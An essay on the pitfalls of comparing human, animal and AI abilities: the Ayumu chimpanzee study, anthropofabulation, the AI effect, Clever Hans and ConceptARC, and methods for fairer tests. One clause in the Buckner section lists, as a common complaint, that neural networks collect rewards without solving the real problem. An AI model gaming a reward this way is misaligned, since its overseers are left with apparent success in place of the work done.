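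### A chimpanzee's memory for numerals

Unequal conditions can also make people look worse than they are. In 2007 Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa of Kyoto University reported a memory test of Ayumu, a young chimpanzee who had learned the order of the numerals 1 to 9. Five numerals appeared on a touchscreen for as little as a fifth of a second before white squares covered them, and Ayumu then touched the squares in the order of the hidden numerals. At the shortest exposure he was right about 80 per cent of the time, while university students were right about 40 per cent of the time.

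Ayumu had practised with numerals on touchscreens for years and the students had not, so the comparison couldn't separate the effects of species and training. Many people still took it to mean that chimpanzees have better short-term memories than humans. Alan Silberberg and David Kearns reported in 2009 that two people matched Ayumu's accuracy after enough practice, though his memory may still be remarkable.

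The problem persists in *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees*, in which four chimpanzees and a handful of people touched four visible numerals in order. Ayumu and another chimpanzee, Cleo, responded in about 700 milliseconds. People took about 1,000 milliseconds when every numeral had one digit and 1,500 when every numeral had two. The other two chimpanzees showed a pattern similar to the people's. The study describes its human participants as naive, so practice could explain much of this gap as well.

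### Comparing animals and machines with ideal humans

In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner warns about a more general mistake he calls anthropofabulation, which is scoring nonhumans against an inflated picture of what people can do. Critics examine a machine's performance closely but seldom examine the human performance they compare it with. For example, a critic might say that a machine that fails the Linda problem has no grasp of probability, forgetting that most students fail it too.

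In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, Buckner argues that four common complaints about neural networks each depend partly on a biased comparison with people. The complaints are that the networks need too much data, break down too easily, can't be understood from outside, and find ways to collect rewards without solving the real problem.

People move their eyes about three times a second, so a child who is awake for 12 hours a day gets about 130,000 glimpses daily, or more than 140 million in three years. A network trained on a million photographs may therefore have had fewer images to learn from than a three-year-old. But the complaint that networks need more data than children still holds for language. A child may hear about 100 million words by the age of 13, while large language models train on trillions, at least 10,000 times as many.

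### Ranking skills by who has them

People can also judge which skills take intelligence in a way that favours themselves. The philosopher Pavese, in *Intelligence Socialism*, criticises the belief that intellectual skills such as mathematics show more intelligence than bodily ones such as carpentry or football. This belief has influenced intelligence tests, which since the early twentieth century have measured verbal and logical skills and left out manual dexterity.

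One argument for ranking language and the skills that depend on it as especially intelligent is that only humans have them. Pavese replies that humans also stand out at skills they share with animals, so human excellence doesn't set language apart. Other primates use tools, for example, but people make a far wider range of them and improve the designs over generations. People are also exceptional long-distance runners among primates, and high jumpers improved greatly when they invented new techniques.

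A simpler flaw in the argument is that a skill isn't intelligent just because only one species has it. A dolphin could use the same reasoning to rank echolocation highest. The difficulty of building a robot that can hold an egg without breaking it doesn't justify reversing the ranking either. Moravec's paradox shows that a skill can be hard to engineer without being hard for people, and Pavese leaves the reversed ranking aside.

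Ranking skills by their uniqueness to humans also has the odd consequence that no machine could ever have one of the most intelligent skills. Once a machine acquires a skill, that skill is no longer unique to humans, so the reason for ranking it highly disappears.

### Taking back the word "intelligent"

Something similar has happened repeatedly in the history of AI. The computer scientist John McCarthy reputedly complained that "as soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore." Many people regarded chess as a high point of human intellect until machines mastered it, and then they saw it as mere calculation. Researchers call this habit the AI effect.

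Withdrawing the word "intelligent" can be reasonable when people have learned that their standard was flawed and aren't just changing it to keep machines out. Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess but could do nothing else, so observers learned that chess was a worse sign of general ability than they had thought.

The neurobiologist Gilestro, in *The Mimicry Trap*, tries to separate the two cases. In his account, people fall into the trap when they do three things together:

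1. They decide in advance that some kind of being can't have an ability.
2. They see it do something that would count as evidence of the ability in anyone else.
3. They call this imitation, instinct or pattern-matching, so that their original view never has to change.

Gilestro finds the same pattern in the treatment of Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman who published a book of poems in 1773. Eighteen prominent men of Boston questioned her and signed a statement that she had written the poems. Thomas Jefferson still refused to call her a poet. Gilestro stresses that he is comparing only the structure of the reasoning, and is not likening the wrong done to her to anything in the debate about AI.

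He also describes experiments on bumblebees, which are close to his own research. Bees watched another bee roll a ball to a target to get sugar water. They later did the same, but used the nearest ball instead of the one the other bee had moved. This counts against simple copying, but sceptics explained it as reflex.

If someone thinks a machine would behave in exactly the same way with or without "real" understanding, its behaviour can't change her mind about whether it understands. Gilestro therefore asks sceptics to say in advance what result would change their minds. The result should be measurable, and it should also count as evidence of intelligence in a person or an animal.

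It is fair to ask sceptics what evidence would change their minds, and many can answer. Someone who thinks a model has memorised its answers, for example, can ask for it to be tested on new problems. Enthusiasts should have to answer the same question, because no result could count against the view of someone who blames every failure on the test and takes every success at face value.

Gilestro is sometimes too quick to see a double standard. In one study he describes, six language models agreed with expert ratings of news sources 85 to 97 per cent of the time, while people without expert training did no better than chance. The researchers still called the models' performance an illusion of knowledge, and Gilestro thinks they were excusing human failure and belittling machine success. But the models' training data may have included information about the outlets' reputations. In that case,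 their answers would be useful but wouldn't show that they could assess an unknown source. Testing them on newly invented outlets would help settle this.

### When human tests overrate machines

An exam can measure an ability well in people and badly in machines because it relies on human abilities tending to go together. A trainee lawyer's exam tests only a sample of the job, but people who answer well can usually do the other parts too.

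Mitchell argues that a test score that shows an ability in a person may not show it in a machine. A model's training data may have included the questions, or enough similar ones for it to piece together an answer. The model may also use a pattern in the test that is unrelated to the ability. GPT-4's reported score on the American bar exam was therefore weaker evidence that it could practise law than the same score would have been for a person.

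She compares this with the case of Clever Hans, a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. In 1904 an official investigation concluded that his abilities were genuine. By 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst had shown that Hans could not answer when the questioner didn't know the answer or when Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. He stopped tapping when he saw small changes in the questioner's expression, which was an impressive ability but not arithmetic.

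Mitchell's group looked for such differences using ConceptARC, a set of coloured-grid puzzles each built around a simple idea, such as inside and outside. They asked people and three AI models, including OpenAI's o3, to produce the answer and state the rule. When people got the grid right, they gave the intended rule about 90 per cent of the time, compared with about 70 per cent for the models. For their other correct grids, the models gave rules that were wrong or that fitted the examples without capturing the intended idea. Some rules relied on the colours' numerical codes, which people never saw.

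The same puzzles could also make the models look worse than they were. When the models received pictures instead of numbers, they sometimes stated the right rule but drew the wrong grid because they misjudged its size. Counting correct grids therefore overrated the models when they received numbers and underrated them when they received pictures. The models date from 2025 and their percentages are a poor guide to later ones, but counting correct answers can still overrate or underrate a model.

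### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel think we should expect such uneven results from AI. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, they call an intelligence familiar to the extent that it thinks or acts like us, and strange to the extent that it doesn't. A strange intelligence may far outperform people on one task, then make an error on the next that hardly any person would make. Both terms are explicitly defined relative to people, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that it matters which people count as "us".

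Changes too subtle for people to see can make an image-recognition program give a picture a completely wrong label. Andrew Ilyas and his colleagues showed in 2019 that the programs were responding consistently to real patterns in the images that people don't notice. Critics have concluded from such errors that the programs understand nothing, but optical illusions fool nearly everyone, and nobody thinks this shows that people lack general intelligence.

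Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject a single scale that runs from narrow AI through human level to superintelligence, because any weighting of different tasks is partly arbitrary. They conclude that one bizarre failure doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence, and that a high IQ score doesn't show that it has a broad range of human abilities. They also expect people to remain better than machines at some things as long as the two differ in design.

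Some comparisons are still possible without a single scale. If a machine did better than people at everything people cared about, it would rank higher however those things were weighted. The weighting matters only when each side is better at something.

A machine's strangeness still matters to anyone who relies on it. A patient can reasonably expect a surgeon who performs heart transplants to know which leg is the left one. With a strange intelligence, success at a hard task is weaker evidence of success at an easy one, so a hospital would have to test it on both.

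### Making the comparison fairer

These authors recommend different precautions, and each would change what a result can show.

| Practice | Recommended by | What it would change |
|---|---|---|
| Give people and machines similar instructions, examples and practice | Millière and Rathkopf | Differences in preparation would no longer look like differences in ability |
| Examine the human score as critically as the machine's | Buckner | Critics could not demand more of machines than people achieve |
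| Test other explanations for a success, and vary the problems | Mitchell | A trick like Clever Hans's would stop working |
| Study the errors and not just the number of them | Mitchell | Users would know more about where the system is likely to fail next |
| Study the model's workings as well as its answers | Millière and Rathkopf | Researchers could tell a missing ability from one that something else suppresses |
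| Name in advance the result that would change the verdict | Gilestro | Neither side could explain away every result |
| Avoid judging overall ability from a few tasks | Chilson and Schwitzgebel | One strange error or one high score would no longer decide the matter |

Millière and Rathkopf warn that researchers who look inside a model can find a pattern that plays no real part in what the model does. Researchers can check whether a pattern matters by altering it and seeing whether the model's answers change.

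The slowest remedy is for other researchers to repeat experiments and try to disprove their conclusions. Mitchell describes a 2007 study in which babies watched a puppet struggle up a hill, helped by one puppet and pushed down by another, and then preferred the helper. In 2012 other researchers noticed that the climber had bounced at the top only when it got help, and found that babies seemed to prefer whichever puppet was paired with the bouncing. The original team disputed this. In 2024 a study across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

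That argument lasted from 2007 to 2024, and babies changed little in that time. AI models change much faster. OpenAI withdrew the two older models in the grammar experiment in January 2024, months before the journal published the reanalysis by Hu and colleagues. Hu and Levy had already urged researchers to use open models because companies were restricting access to the probabilities. Open models also let other researchers keep a copy and repeat the experiment years later.
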